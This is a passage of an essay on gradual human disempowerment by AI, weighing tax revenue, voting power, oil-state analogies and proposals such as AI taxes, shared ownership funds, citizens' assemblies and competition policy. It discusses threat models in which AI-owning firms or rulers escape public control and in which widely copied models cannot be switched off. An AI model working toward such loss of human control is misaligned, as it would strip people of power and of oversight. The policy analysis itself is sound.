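Dingel and Neiman's upper estimate is that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. If taxes on pay supply 67% of federal receipts, those jobs supply about 31%, or somewhat more because they pay better and are taxed at higher rates. Losing all of that would cause a severe budget crisis. But the government would still get about a third of its current revenue from the pay of people whom AI couldn't replace, so it would have a strong reason to keep them healthy and working.

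These workers could also still strike, and electricians who maintain data centres might have more bargaining power than ever. That power would weaken if millions of former office workers retrained and could replace them. It could also protect only the strikers, since a strike for higher electricians' pay would not help an unemployed bookkeeper.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that people may continue to do manual work for a while, because they expect a shortage of capable robots to hold back the transformation of the physical world. Mostaque also expects that shortage to last until at least 2035. If so, people would keep much of their bargaining power until then, seven years after his thousand-day window closes. The window could still matter if governments made hard-to-reverse decisions before 2028, such as automating their police, but AI's ability to do office work wouldn't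 by itself produce lock-in.

### Can votes replace economic power?

People can vote without being useful to the economy, as US pensioners do. According to UA.News, the government spent nearly $1.7 trillion on Social Security and nearly $1.1 trillion on Medicare in fiscal 2026. Together, the two programmes make up about 38% of federal spending, and most of the money goes to people who have stopped working. Politicians protect these programmes because pensioners vote in large numbers.

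The comparison is imperfect because pensioners paid into the system while they worked, and younger voters support it partly because they expect to benefit later. If most adults lived on public money, it would have to come from a small number of very rich companies, which would have the motive and the means to resist paying. Kulveit and colleagues add that a basic income would give the state economic leverage over people by making them dependent on it. Drago and Laine think competition between countries would also discourage public support, since a government that spent its AI revenue on its people could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

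These are good reasons to expect pressure on elected governments, but governments don't always give in to it. Rich democracies already spend a lot on people who will never work again, despite competition from countries that spend less. Laine himself calls democracy the best thing in people's favour. The danger is much greater for people outside liberal democracies, and he notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in one.

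Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. Drago and Laine argue that few countries can copy Norway, because it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Their argument is less worrying for established democracies, which already meet the condition that protected Norway.

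Oil-rich autocracies have differed widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog suggests that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine think advanced AI would remove this protection, because a government could detect most plots early and use cheap armed drones against an uprising. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later.

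Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse is taking hold. That share averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, and they expect it to rise towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil or the 75% that Saudi Arabia does. In the United States, the share is about 7% and fell this year. But it could stay low despite the curse if AI companies became powerful enough to keep their taxes low.

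### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Several proposals could at least keep more options open.

| Proposal | What people would keep | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax AI and share the money | Income and public services | A tax that companies can't avoid by moving | People depend on the government that pays them |
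| Require humans to make certain decisions | The final say | Agreement between competing countries | Firms and governments gain by evading it |
| Build AI that works with people | Bargaining power at work | A person with AI has to do better than AI alone | It fails once the person adds nothing |
| Spread ownership of AI companies | Income that doesn't depend on a job | A very large fund, or shares for everyone | Governments can cut payments and people can sell shares |
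| Give citizens' assemblies real power | A direct say in decisions | Laws that bind the government | The government has to obey those laws |

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may lose influence to one that doesn't. They also recommend measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Companies would have to disclose how they make decisions, but the results could warn voters while they can still act.

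Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they recommend tools that rely on human judgement and models that small businesses can adapt using their local knowledge. For more than a decade, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. But Drago and Laine based their hopes partly on METR's older trend, which suggested that AI would take almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. At the recent pace, AI would reach that point around April 2028, so there may be much less time to build these tools than they expected.

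Spreading ownership would work even after people's work no longer added economic value, but it would take a lot of money. If a fund can pay out 4% of its value each year, it needs $400,000 per person to pay each one $16,000 a year, or about $107 trillion for all American adults. That is probably more than the combined value of every company on the US stock market, so the fund would have to start small and grow with AI.

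Payments from public funds also depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half and the state's highest court upheld the decision. Giving people their own shares would avoid that risk, but they could sell them too cheaply. Russia distributed privatisation vouchers to its citizens in the early 1990s, and many people who needed cash sold theirs at low prices to the investors who later controlled the companies.

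*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to Drago and Laine, recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lottery. An assembly would be harder for AI companies to lobby than a parliament, since nobody knows in advance who the members will be and the members don't need money for re-election, but it wouldn't help against a government willing to ignore it.

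Carvalho emphasises competition policy. He fears that a few AI companies could absorb much of the economy and then threaten to cut off a country's access to AI, much as workers can threaten to strike. Blocking mergers and keeping several suppliers in business would weaken that threat. Unlike most other proposals, competition policy uses laws that many governments already have.

Some of these aims conflict. Drago and Laine want many people and firms to have their own AI, and they oppose putting the most capable systems under one national or global authority, because whoever ran that authority would have enormous power. But once thousands of firms have their own copies, no government can switch the systems off, whether to abuse that power or to use it as the United States did with Fable 5. Developers could compromise by publishing each model's weights about a year after its release, when they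 knew more about its effects. People could still withdraw the newest abilities, but only during that year.
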